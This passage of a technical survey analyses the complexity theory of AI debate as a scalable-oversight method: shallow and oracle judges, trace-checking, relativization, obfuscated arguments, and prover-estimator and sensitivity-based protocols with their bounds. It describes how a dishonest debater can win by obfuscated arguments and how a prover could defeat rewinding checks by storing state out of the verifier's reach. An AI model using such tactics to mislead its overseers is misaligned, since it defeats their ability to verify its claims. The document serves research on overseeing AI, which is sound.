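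A real network has, say, 16 bits per number. Since 16 is the base-2 logarithm of 65,536, a judge that reads about 65,000 tokens could be an example of either case. The theory differs between the two cases only in how it extrapolates to longer texts.

A one-pass judge probably cannot handle deep nesting. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) gives the example of evaluating a tree of nested operations, which is hard for NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most theorists believe, every one-pass transformer fails on some sufficiently large trees.

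### Letting the judge write before it answers

A judge can compute more sequential steps than its fixed depth allows by writing intermediate text and reading it back (*chain of thought*). The table lists the bounds that Kolaitis and Sengupta report for logarithmic precision.

| Tokens written, for a text of length $n$ | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still within TC⁰ |
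| Proportional to $n$ | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P |

The last two rows assume an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the positions with the highest score. In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, and the tokens it writes record the machine's state, the symbol the machine writes and the direction its head moves. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent step at that position, and reads the symbol the machine wrote there.

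The extra steps don't have to be text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that run the same layers repeatedly before producing output. Such a model can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

However, these results concern weights that someone has set by hand. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* reports a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers with chain of thought that must also work on inputs longer than those in training. In their model of learning, with a finite alphabet and standard position encodings, such transformers can learn only what lies within TC⁰. A judge trained on short debates may therefore never learn some polynomial-time checks, even though suitable weights for them exist. The theorem depends on that model of learning,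 but it is a good reason to ask what a judge within TC⁰ can do.

### Shallow judges when the debaters take turns

Suppose an alternating debate has a polynomial-time judge whose computation is too deep for one pass. The proposer, who wants this judge to accept, can write out the computation so that a shallow judge only has to check it.

1. The debaters exchange messages as before.
2. The proposer adds one last message, a *trace* that lists the output of every gate in the original judge's circuit, given the question and the transcript.
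3. The shallow judge compares every listed output with the gate's inputs. It accepts if all of them are correct and the final output is 1.

If the original judge would accept, the true trace passes. If it would reject, no trace passes, because the question and the transcript fix the circuit's inputs, and if every gate is computed correctly, the final output must be 0. The extra message therefore doesn't change the result of any possible debate, so the value of the game stays the same. Debates with shallow judges can still decide every problem in PSPACE.

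For example, suppose the original judge accepts if the transcript contains an odd number of 1s. No AC⁰ circuit can test this for transcripts of every length. For the transcript 1011, the proposer writes the trace 1, 1, 0, 1, where each bit says whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Each bit follows from the one before it and the transcript bit at the same position, so every check involves at most three bits. For the transcript 1010, the true trace is 1, 1, 0, 0, so any trace that ends in 1 must contain a wrong step.

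The checks do not depend on each other, so a network can do them all at once. If a gate computes $c = a$ AND $b$, a correct trace has to satisfy three conditions: $c$ implies $a$, $c$ implies $b$, and $a$ and $b$ together imply $c$. Each condition is a *clause*, an OR of a few *literals*, where a literal is a bit $x$ or its negation $1-x$. The judge is then

$$J \;=\; \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\textstyle\sum \text{literals in the clause}\big)\Big).$$

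Each inner unit outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 otherwise, so the outer unit outputs 1 only if every clause is true. This network has two layers, however deep the original circuit was. So computing the value of an alternating debate is PSPACE-hard even for two-layer networks when the judge is part of the input. The earlier caveat that hardness for circuits carries over only to networks that can become deeper does not apply to these debates.

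The two-layer network has different weights for every circuit. A transformer that uses the same weights for every question must instead find each gate's inputs by attention, but looking up a bit at a given address is also an AC⁰ task. Some debates don't need the trace. In the halving debate about a machine's computation, the judge checks a single step. A constant-depth circuit can find the start of this step from the latest round in which the opponent disputed the second half, and the end from the latest round in which the opponent disputed the first half.

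The main drawback is the length of the trace. For the judge with a billion weights considered earlier, whose circuit had about $10^{16}$ gates, the trace would fill more than a petabyte. Traces are more realistic when the original judge runs a short program, such as a test of a piece of code. If the judge writes its own chain of thought instead, the proposer doesn't need to know the judge's circuit, but the judge must have learned to produce the steps and has to produce them one by one rather than check them in parallel.

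### Shallow judges in a simultaneous exchange

The trace of $J(a,b)$ depends on the whole transcript, but in a simultaneous exchange the first debater knows only its own text $a$ and the second knows only $b$. To write the trace, either debater would have to guess the other's text, which succeeds with negligible probability when there are $10^{940}$ possibilities.

Each debater can still write a useful partial trace if the judge scores the two texts separately and then compares the scores, because each debater can append the calculation of its own score. The judge's calculation can't be split this way in the game for problems in MA, where the two debaters jointly supply the random bits for a test of the first debater's proof. Neither debater knows the combined bits when writing, and the test is sound only because of this.

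If the debate has one more turn, in which the proposer writes the trace after both texts are public, its value is the same as with the original judge. The difficulty arises only if the debate must end with the simultaneous exchange.

Computing the exact value of a game can be just as hard when the judge is weak. *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete* (Ianovski, 2014) considers games in which each player sets some true-or-false variables and a logical formula determines the winner. Formulas are weaker than circuits because a formula cannot reuse an intermediate result without writing it out again. Deciding whether the value of such a game reaches a given threshold is still EXP-complete.

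Ianovski adapts the proof by Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor. The first player names a claim about an exponentially long computation, such as "cell 40 contains a 1 at step 900". The second player names a rule that relates a cell's contents to its neighbourhood one step earlier. The payoff depends on whether the claim is the rule's conclusion, one of its premises or neither. Because a formula can only determine who wins, the game replaces each fractional payoff with a side bet. For a payoff of 3/4, the first player could pick three consecutive numbers on a circle of four and win unless the second player names the fourth.

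Most of the formula consists of tests of whether two binary numbers are equal, consecutive or in order. The paper's test for addition needs repair because it ignores carries that pass through several digits, but correct tests exist. All the tests have constant-depth versions, so the hardness result should extend to judges in AC⁰.

No published result appears to settle how hard it is to approximate the game's value when the judge has constant depth. The upper bound proved by Fortnow and colleagues still applies, because it covers every judge. Their proof of hardness for promise-$S_2$P uses arbitrary polynomial-time checks of both messages and does not carry over to constant-depth judges.

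A simple game gives a lower bound. It is based on the problem of deciding, for a logical formula written as an AND of clauses, whether the largest satisfying assignment is odd when read as a binary number. This problem is complete for P$^{\text{NP}}$. Each debater submits an assignment, which is valid if it satisfies the formula and is odd for the first debater or even for the second. If only one assignment is valid, the debater who submitted it wins. If both are valid, the debater with the larger number wins, and if neither is, the second debater wins. The debater who is right can always win, by submitting the largest satisfying assignment if there is one, so the value is 1 or 0. The judge only has to check clauses and compare two numbers, both of which can be done in constant depth.

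Approximating the value with a shallow judge is therefore P$^{\text{NP}}$-hard and no harder than promise-$S_2$P. These two bounds may coincide. If certain problems need circuits of exponential size, as many theorists expect, then randomness does not help polynomial-time algorithms that have an NP oracle. The algorithm of Fortnow and colleagues would then have a deterministic version, and approximation would be equally hard for shallow and arbitrary judges.

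### Judges that read only a few bits

A judge can also be weak in the sense that it reads very little. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor studied *probabilistically checkable debate systems*, in which the referee tosses coins to decide which parts of the transcript to read. It must always name the proposer as winner if the claim is true and the proposer plays well. If the claim is false, a good opponent must win with probability at least 2/3. The class PCD$(r,q)$ contains the problems that such debates can decide if the referee tosses $O(r)$ coins and reads $O(q)$ bits of the transcript. As Feigenbaum reports, they proved that

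$$\text{PSPACE} = \text{PCD}(\log n, 1).$$

The referee thus reads a constant number of bits of a polynomially long debate. Logarithmically many coin tosses let it choose among polynomially many tests. For example, 20 tosses select one of about a million. The players have to encode their moves so that any lie makes a large share of the tests fail. In an ordinary trace, a liar could confine its error to one gate in a million, and checking random gates would rarely find it. The same equation holds if the opponent chooses its moves at random.

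The theorem also has consequences for judges that return graded scores. Each test reads a constant number of bits, so a constant number of clauses can express it, say $k$, with a few extra variables for the proposer to set at the end. Let the judge's score be the share of the $m$ clauses in all the tests that the debate satisfies:

$$J \;=\; 1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\textstyle\sum \text{literals in the clause}\big).$$

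If the claim is true, the proposer can reach a score of 1. If it is false, the opponent can make at least two thirds of the tests fail, and each failed test violates at least one of its $k$ clauses, so the score is at most $1-\frac{2}{3k}$. Estimating the value to within a fixed error is therefore PSPACE-hard, even for a judge with a single layer of ReLU units.

#### Queries without coins

*Debate is efficient with your time* gives a similar result for a deterministic judge. The *debate query complexity* of a function is the fewest bits the judge needs to read from the question and the transcript together. If a circuit of $s$ gates computes the function, the judge needs at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits to decide between Alice, who argues that the output is 0, and Bob, who argues that it is 1.

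1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose listed output does not follow from its inputs, or the final gate if Alice herself has listed it as 1.
3. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, then Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs.

The paper calls this method cross-examination, but it does not use copies that forget, unlike Barnes and Christiano's version. The method can also be applied to another judge's verdict. A judge that reads 57 bits could replace the billion-weight judge with its $10^{16}$ gates, although Alice would still have to write the petabyte.

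A second method needs a much shorter transcript if the circuit is shallow. Alice and Bob start at the final gate and work back toward the circuit's input. At an AND gate that supposedly outputs 0, Alice points to one of its inputs that she says is 0. At an OR gate that supposedly outputs 0, Bob points to one of its inputs that he says is 1. They end at a bit of the circuit's input, and the judge reads that bit. The judge needs one more bit than the circuit has levels.

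This suits one-pass transformers, because any TC⁰ circuit has an equivalent circuit of two-input gates with logarithmic depth. If each of a model's 100 layers became a few hundred levels of gates, the debaters could settle what its verdict would be in tens of thousands of one-bit moves instead of $10^{16}$.

The main theorem of *Debate is efficient with your time* is that the functions a judge can decide with $O(\log n)$ queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class allows polynomial memory and an *advice string*, which is extra information of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the question. One direction of the proof applies cross-examination to the polynomial-size judge of an ordinary debate. The other direction uses the fact that a judge that reads $a\log_2 n$ bits has at most $n^a$ possible sequences of answers, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything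 it does and serve as the advice string. Rounds that the judge never reads can be dropped, with each honest debater imagining an arbitrary reply, so the transcript also has polynomial length.

If a function depends on every bit of the question, the judge needs at least $\log_2 n$ queries, since fewer could not reach all $n$ bits. Randomness can lower this by at most about three queries. This does not contradict the constant number of bits read in PCD$(\log n,1)$, because the referee's reads of the question are not counted there.

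The constant in the theorem's $O(\log n)$ upper bound depends on the problem. For a question of a million bits, the lower bound is 20 queries, and the upper bound is 63 if the judge has $n^3$ gates. The paper's conclusion says that about 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

Closing such gaps by raising the lower bound would be very hard. If some problem in NP needed $\log_2 n + 6$ queries, the upper bound of $\log_2 s + 3$ would imply that its circuits have at least $8n$ gates. The best known lower bound for any explicit problem in NP is about $5n$ gates. Proving that a million-bit question sometimes takes 26 queries rather than 20 would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

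The paper treats the number of queries as a measure of human effort. This makes sense for formal traces, where each bit has a fixed meaning. In a prose argument, a person has to understand the surrounding passage before any single word is useful, so a count of a few dozen bits may be a poor estimate of how long judging takes.

### Judges fixed after training

A trained judge is one network with a bounded context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as a typical size. Only finitely many texts fit in such a window, so statements about growth rates do not apply directly to the network.

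Complexity theory applies to a judge only if we treat it as one member of an infinite family, which can be defined in more than one way. Expressivity results for transformers keep the weights fixed and let the text grow, much as one finite automaton can read strings of any length. If a developer instead trains a new, larger judge for every longer context, the judges are closer to a non-uniform family, and their weights serve as the advice string in PSPACE/poly.

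The general upper bounds, such as the one on the length of near-optimal lists, hold for every judge, including the one a developer has trained. Worst-case hardness for either kind of family does not show that this particular judge is hard to play against.

How hard a game is to play depends on the judge's weights as well as its architecture. If the last layer's weights are all zero, the judge gives every transcript the same score and the game is trivial. With other weights, the same network might score each debater's text separately and subtract one score from the other, so each debater would just look for the text that scores highest. A third set of weights might make the network check the clauses of a formula, and the debate would become the quantified formula game.

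Clause checking may be the most relevant of these cases for a general-purpose judge. Suppose the question can contain a formula and the instruction that the first debater wins if the debaters' choices make the formula true. If one judge follows this instruction correctly for formulas of every length, optimal play is PSPACE-hard, even though the judge's weights never change. Checking clauses takes only constant depth, so neither the limit on one-pass transformers nor the learning theorem of Kraus and colleagues rules out such a judge. A judge reliable enough to be useful on a wide range of questions may therefore also make optimal play intractable in the worst case.

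## Judges that can only be queried, and debaters with limited computation

Several of the constructions so far require knowing the judge's circuit. For example, a proposer cannot write out a trace of every gate without knowing what the gates are. But nobody can write down a circuit for a human judge, and a company that sells access to a model may keep its weights secret. Such a judge is an *oracle*, meaning that others can ask it for verdicts but cannot inspect how it reaches them.

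Being able to read a judge's weights can make it much easier to find a text the judge accepts. If a judge accepts exactly one of the $2^{40}$ possible 40-bit texts, someone who can only query it needs about 550 billion attempts on average to find that text, while someone who can read the weights may find it stored in a single layer.

In most theoretical work on debate, the oracle answers small questions instead of scoring whole transcripts. It might say whether one passage of a contract is acceptable. A simple program, the verifier, decides which question to ask and names the winner. The computation in dispute can query the same oracle, as when a reviewer's instructions are to check every passage and count the faults. The aim is to settle the result with far fewer questions than the computation itself would ask. (These oracles return verdicts. The best-response oracles in some learning algorithms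 return moves.)

### Relativization

A proof *relativizes* if it still holds when every machine in it may query the same oracle. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE relativizes. If the machine in the halving debate can query an oracle, the debaters still narrow their dispute to a single step. If that step is a query, the verifier makes the same query and compares the answers. The algorithm for the upper bound relativizes too, because it only needs to run the judge.

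For example, suppose Alice claims that an oracle accepts an odd number of the $2^{40}$ texts. She says whether the number accepted is odd among texts that begin with 0, and whether it is odd among texts that begin with 1. Exactly one of the two numbers must be odd. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they split that half the same way. After 40 rounds one text remains, and the verifier queries the oracle once to check Alice's claim about it.

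The proof that a single prover can reach PSPACE does not relativize, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate*. It uses arithmetization, which replaces "$a$ AND $b$" with $ab$ and "NOT $a$" with $1-a$. The verifier can then evaluate the formula with numbers such as 5 in place of bits, but an oracle accepts only bits. Some polynomial agrees with the oracle on every text, but computing its value at a random point can require the oracle's verdict on every text.

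Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that no other method can fill this gap. They showed that if an oracle accepts or rejects each text by a coin toss, then with probability 1 a single prover cannot decide every problem in PSPACE relative to that oracle. Their counterexample is the parity question that Alice and Bob settled with one query.

To see why, suppose a verifier asks at most a million questions about 40-bit texts. Averaged over all the texts, the probability that it asks about a given one is below one in a million, so at least one text has a probability that low. Changing the oracle's verdict on that text alone changes the count from odd to even, which changes the correct answer. But the prover can carry on as before, and the verifier will notice the change only if it asks about that text. Its probability of accepting therefore drops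 by less than one in a million, when it should drop from above 2/3 to below 1/3.

Chang and colleagues pair up all oracles in this way. Any given verifier fails on more than a third of the oracles once the texts are long enough, whatever the verdicts on shorter texts, so its chance of being right at every length is 0. They prove the same for some problems in coNP, and for NEXP with several cooperating provers.

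The result depends on the gap, since Chang and colleagues also show that without one, as in games against nature, a single prover can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE relative to every oracle. Their proof uses the halving debate with a random opponent, who in the parity example may catch a liar with probability only $2^{-40}$. When the judge is an oracle, the game therefore needs a second debater to make the gap between true and false claims large enough to observe.

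Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. That requirement is reasonable for human judges, but too strict for a neural judge with known weights. The 1992 paper warns against reading too much into random oracles. The theorem that a single prover can reach PSPACE is a counterexample to the conjecture in the paper's title, which holds that whatever is true for almost all oracles is also true without one.

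### What known weights restore

If the judge's weights are known, so is its circuit, and a prover and verifier can turn each gate into a polynomial. A single prover can then convince a verifier of any claim in PSPACE, including claims about what the judge would output.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed a more practical protocol, in which a prover running in time polynomial in the number of gates shows what a circuit outputs. The verifier's work grows with the input's length and the circuit's depth, but only with a power of the logarithm of the number of gates. For a judge with $10^{16}$ gates, the base-2 logarithm is about 53. Someone who doesn't trust the operator of a large judge could use such a protocol to check that a verdict came from the published weights, though not that the verdict was right.

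The protocol requires a circuit regular enough for a short program to generate. A trained network's weights aren't this regular, so the verifier has to read them as part of the input or process them once in advance. Reading a billion weights is still much less work than evaluating $10^{16}$ gates.

### One prover and a closed judge

No efficient single-prover protocol works for every computation that queries an oracle. Chen and colleagues attribute the proof to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. For example, if the output depends on each of a million random verdicts, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore study two special cases.

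In the first, the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. Their cheapest protocol for this case works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to this record.
2. It gives a short proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
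3. The verifier picks a few entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded answers must be wrong. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, 60 random checks find a wrong answer with about 95% probability, whether the computation involves a thousand questions or a billion. A wrong answer can also change the later questions, so the formal definition of robustness requires recomputing them after each change.

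Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when the oracle is a person, because human answers contain errors anyway. But their leading example, a contract in which every passage has to be correct, is not robust, since one bad passage among 1,000 changes the result. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against random mistakes, but it doesn't make an all-or-nothing check robust in their sense. If five people review each of the 1,000 passages, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still change the result. Asking whether most of the passages are well drafted would suit the protocol better, provided the answer isn't close.

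In the second case, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, and the computation need not be robust. The prover commits to one polynomial $G$ that encodes all the questions and another, $F$, that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point $u$ and checks whether $F(u) = O(G(u))$, where $O$ is the oracle. Because two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, the verifier catches a false record with high probability using this single query. The oracle must, however, be able to answer at points that don't encode any real question. A database can be extended to do this, but a person can't. A deep network is not an obvious candidate, because each layer of multiplications can double the degree.

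*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) returns to robust computations and replaces the cryptographic commitment with a reset. The prover computes a long encoded record but doesn't send it. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the prover to its state just after computing the record, and asks for another. The prover can't adapt its answers to earlier questions because it has no memory of them. Cross-examination relies on the same lack of memory. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

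The table gives the resources required, ignoring constant factors, logarithmic factors, and factors that depend on the desired level of certainty. The input has length $n$, and the computation's circuit has depth $D$. The computation makes $\ell$ oracle queries in $a$ successive batches, where each batch may depend on the answers to earlier ones.

| Protocol | Secure against | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
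|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no cryptography (Chen and colleagues) | Any prover | $a/\varepsilon$ | $a(\varepsilon \ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | $aD$ |
| Robust, with cryptography (Chen and colleagues) | Polynomial-time provers | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon + n$ | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle (Chen and colleagues) | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | $n$ | Polylogarithmic |
| Robust, with rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | Any prover the verifier can reset | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon + n$ plus the output length, after preprocessing | Logarithmic |

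Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a sparse digit classifier as the oracle, the kind of judge used in the MNIST debate. Their circuits contained between 256 and 67 million oracle gates. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries, with at most a $2^{-40}$ chance of accepting a false result. So few random checks can achieve that bound only if a false result requires a large share of wrong answers, which suggests that the test circuits were very robust. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million oracle gates, and took an eighth as long as direct evaluation on the largest circuit.

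### Obfuscated arguments

In the parity debate, the verifier needs only one query, but Bob has to know which half of the texts Alice has miscounted, and finding out may take a trillion queries. Computational demands like this cause the obfuscated arguments problem from the background section, in which the honest debater has a winning reply but cannot compute it.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often exploit this in tests with human debaters and judges. They had no fix for the problem and thought it might be an important limitation of debate.

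Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose $x$ is the product of two random 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that $x$ is prime. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows both debaters that she is wrong. Alice still divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of $x$. Bob picks an interval, she divides it into ten again, and so on for about 600 rounds, until the judge can check the last claim with one division.

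Bob's winning reply in every round is to pick an interval that contains a factor. But finding these intervals amounts to factoring $x$, which no known efficient algorithm can do. Picking at random succeeds with a probability of roughly $10^{-600}$. If the available strategies are networks that can't factor $x$, none of them produces the winning sequence of replies, and Alice wins almost every time. Restricting the strategies changes the value of the game, even though the judge makes no mistakes and both debaters know the correct answer.

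Part of the problem is that Alice chooses the argument. Bob could win easily if the rules let him present the Miller–Rabin test instead. The protocols below limit Alice's advantage from this choice in three ways.

### Writing out the whole argument

In the basic case of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the debaters argue about the result of following fixed instructions, some of which call for a human judgement. One debater, Alice, writes out every step. The other, Bob, follows the same instructions and finds the first step where his result differs from hers, and the judge checks that step. An honest debater can always win using about as much computation as it takes to carry out the instructions.

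The drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in the earlier code review example, the coder would have to document every part of the program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) observes that an argument written out for a human judge can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI system could judge is short. Debaters may then want to expand only the disputed parts, which brings back the risk of obfuscation.

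### Estimating probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, a protocol that expands only part of the argument. Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with this probability matches her answer.
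2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the question into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random, and a fixed rule turns it into an answer to the question.
4. Alice wins or loses her bet according to how far this answer lies above or below Bob's earlier probability.
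5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with it as the question. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows which one it is. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If a single false subclaim refutes the main claim, this agrees with an earlier estimate that the main claim is false. However Alice picks subclaims to bet on, about 90% of her picks will be true, so her bets break even on average.

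An honest Alice needs arguments that don't depend too delicately on any one subclaim. A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each answer separately is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Without this condition, a dishonest Bob could misstate ten probabilities slightly and change the conclusion completely. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so that Bob loses more in the round that exposes his lie than he gained in earlier rounds.

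If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a $\rho$-stable decomposition of depth $d$, she can guarantee an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. Conversely, for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta .$$

This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so being delicate doesn't help a false argument win, though a correct but delicate argument may lose. An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each answer instead.

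Bob's circuit has size $O(q\,2^{3q}\,n d^2/\eta^2)$ and can query Alice's strategy at every gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat $q$ as a constant and describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the constants can be very large. With ten subclaims ($q = 10$), $2^{3q}$ is about a billion. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, $1/\eta^2$ must be about $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ for the theorem to show that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions in equilibrium. The theorem's assumptions about what Alice can answer and about stability can then each fail on at most one question in about 410,000.

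The proof also doesn't give a way to find Bob. It improves his estimates step by step, each time using a test that can still distinguish them from the truth. These steps require knowing the truth, which takes exponential computation. The theorem shows that a fairly small circuit for Bob exists, but training would have to find it by other means.

### Rejecting sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Bob can object that an argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. If it isn't, he can pick subclaims at random with suitable probabilities.

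The protocol measures sensitivity as follows. Alice answers each of $q$ subclaims, and a rule $f$ combines the answers into a conclusion. A *sensitive block* is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Give each subclaim a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The *fractional block sensitivity* of $f$ at Alice's answers is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

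$$\rho \;=\; \min \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{q} t_i \;:\; t_i \ge 0, \;\; \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B \Big\}.$$

If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would change the conclusion. The weights $t_i$ of these answers sum to at least 1, out of a total of $\rho$. If Bob picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, he picks one that Alice answered wrongly with probability at least $1/\rho$, without knowing the answer to any subclaim.

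Take a claim that is true if a majority of the published papers on a topic support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be among those she has wrongly counted as supporting it. A random paper from her two thirds is then a lie with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac14 ,$$

so $\rho = 4$. With 60 papers, Alice counts 40 as supporting the claim, and at least ten of those must be wrong for the majority to disappear. A weight of 1/10 on each of the 40 gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1 and adds up to 4. The next table varies the number of papers that she counts as supporting the claim.

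| Rule for 60 papers | Counted as supporting | Errors needed to reverse the conclusion | $\rho$ | Bob's chance of finding a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half must support the claim | 60 | 30 | 2 | 50% |
| More than half | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 40% |
| More than half | 40 | 10 | 4 | 25% |
| More than half | 36 | 6 | 6 | 17% |
| More than half | 31 | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| All must support the claim | 60 | 1 | 60 | 2% |

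Chen and colleagues' definition of robustness corresponds to giving every answer the same weight. If Bob picked one paper uniformly from all 60, he would find one of the ten lies with probability only 1/6. He can do better by ignoring the 20 papers that Alice doesn't rely on.

In the full protocol, Alice and Bob repeat this over $d$ levels. At each level, Alice must give answers that imply her previous claim, and she loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$. Otherwise Bob samples a subclaim, which becomes the next question. At the bottom, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's. Alice always wins if she is honest and has a suitable decomposition. If her initial claim is false, she loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so repeating the protocol $O(\rho^d \log n)$ times catches the false claim with probability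 at least $1 - 1/\text{poly}(n)$.

For example, suppose a claim depends on 60 subclaims, each of those on 60 more, and so on for five levels. The bottom level then has about 780 million questions. If every vote in this tree is as clear as 40 to 20, the protocols compare as follows.

| Protocol | Questions to the judge | Work for the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | About 780 million answers to write and check |
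| Prover-estimator debate | One per debate, with on the order of 1,000 debates before training gets a useful signal | Probabilities for $2^{60}$ combinations of answers in each round |
| Sensitivity-based debate | About 4,700 for a 99% chance of catching a lie | At most 1.4 million answers from Alice |

The last row assumes that Alice can answer any subclaim without exploring the tree below it. Bob also has to solve the linear program that defines $\rho$. This program can have up to $2^q$ constraints, but symmetry makes it easy to solve for a majority vote.

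The protocol stops the argument about factors immediately. The claim "None of these ten intervals contains a factor" is false if any one of its ten parts is false, so its sensitivity is 10, and Alice loses if the limit is lower. She would lose with this argument even if $x$ really were prime, so she would have to find another. Mathematical proofs generally fail this test because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could settle mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

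### When a guarantee depends on the opponent

A strategy is *dominant* if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues show that honesty is dominant in their protocol. Alice wins whatever Bob does if she is right, but if she is wrong and the debate is repeated enough times, Bob can sample and win with overwhelming probability, whatever Alice does. In a single run, Bob could do better than sampling if he knew which answer was false. The guarantee applies to each question separately.

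The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is a *Stackelberg* guarantee, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her on average over the questions, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. Using the minimax theorem to combine these Bobs into one who works against every dishonest Alice would require a good reply to every mixture of Alice's strategies, but the guarantee only provides replies to individual strategies.

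This difference affects training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she faces an opponent adapted to her current strategy. If Bob lags behind, Alice can be rewarded for lying. In the sensitivity-based protocol, a fixed program could calculate the sampling probabilities and play Bob's part, so only Alice would need training. The debate then becomes a proof in which one prover answers random questions. It avoids the impossibility result of Chang and colleagues because the resources it needs grow with sensitivity.

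### The black-box lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better when the participants can learn the judge's verdicts only by asking. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into one *checker* that can see the entire tree of subclaims and talk to Alice. They assume that every step in the tree has sensitivity at least $\rho$ and that the questions at the bottom are all different. Then, for any checker that asks at most $m$ questions, a second oracle exists that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most $m\rho^{-d}$.

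This oracle depends on how often the checker asks each question. At a step with sensitivity $\rho$, some sensitive block receives at most a fraction $1/\rho$ of the checker's queries. Choosing such a block at every level gives a set of bottom-level questions that receives at most a fraction $\rho^{-d}$. Reversing the oracle's answers to exactly these questions reverses the conclusion, and the checker can't detect the change unless it asks one of them.

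A checker that is right with probability at least 90% for both oracles therefore needs at least $0.8\rho^d$ queries, or 820 in the example with $\rho = 4$ and five levels. In general, $\Omega(\rho^d)$ queries are necessary, which matches the number the protocol needs for a constant chance of success. In the parity debate, flipping the parity of either half flips the parity of the total, so $\rho = 2$, and 40 levels require on the order of $2^{40}$ queries.

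The lower bound is consistent with the debates that need only one query, because it counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's. In the parity debate and in doubly-efficient debate, the judge makes one query because Bob has already worked out the other answers. The bound also applies only when the tree defines the truth, so it doesn't apply to whether $x$ is prime, which the Miller–Rabin test settles without querying the judge.

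Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. They doubt that methods like arithmetization could work for human judgement, since someone would have to "read the code" behind it. With an open neural judge, the code is available. Even with a closed judge, a debater that has learned to predict most of its verdicts already has information that the lower bound assumes it can get only by querying the judge.

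## Finding good strategies against a neural judge

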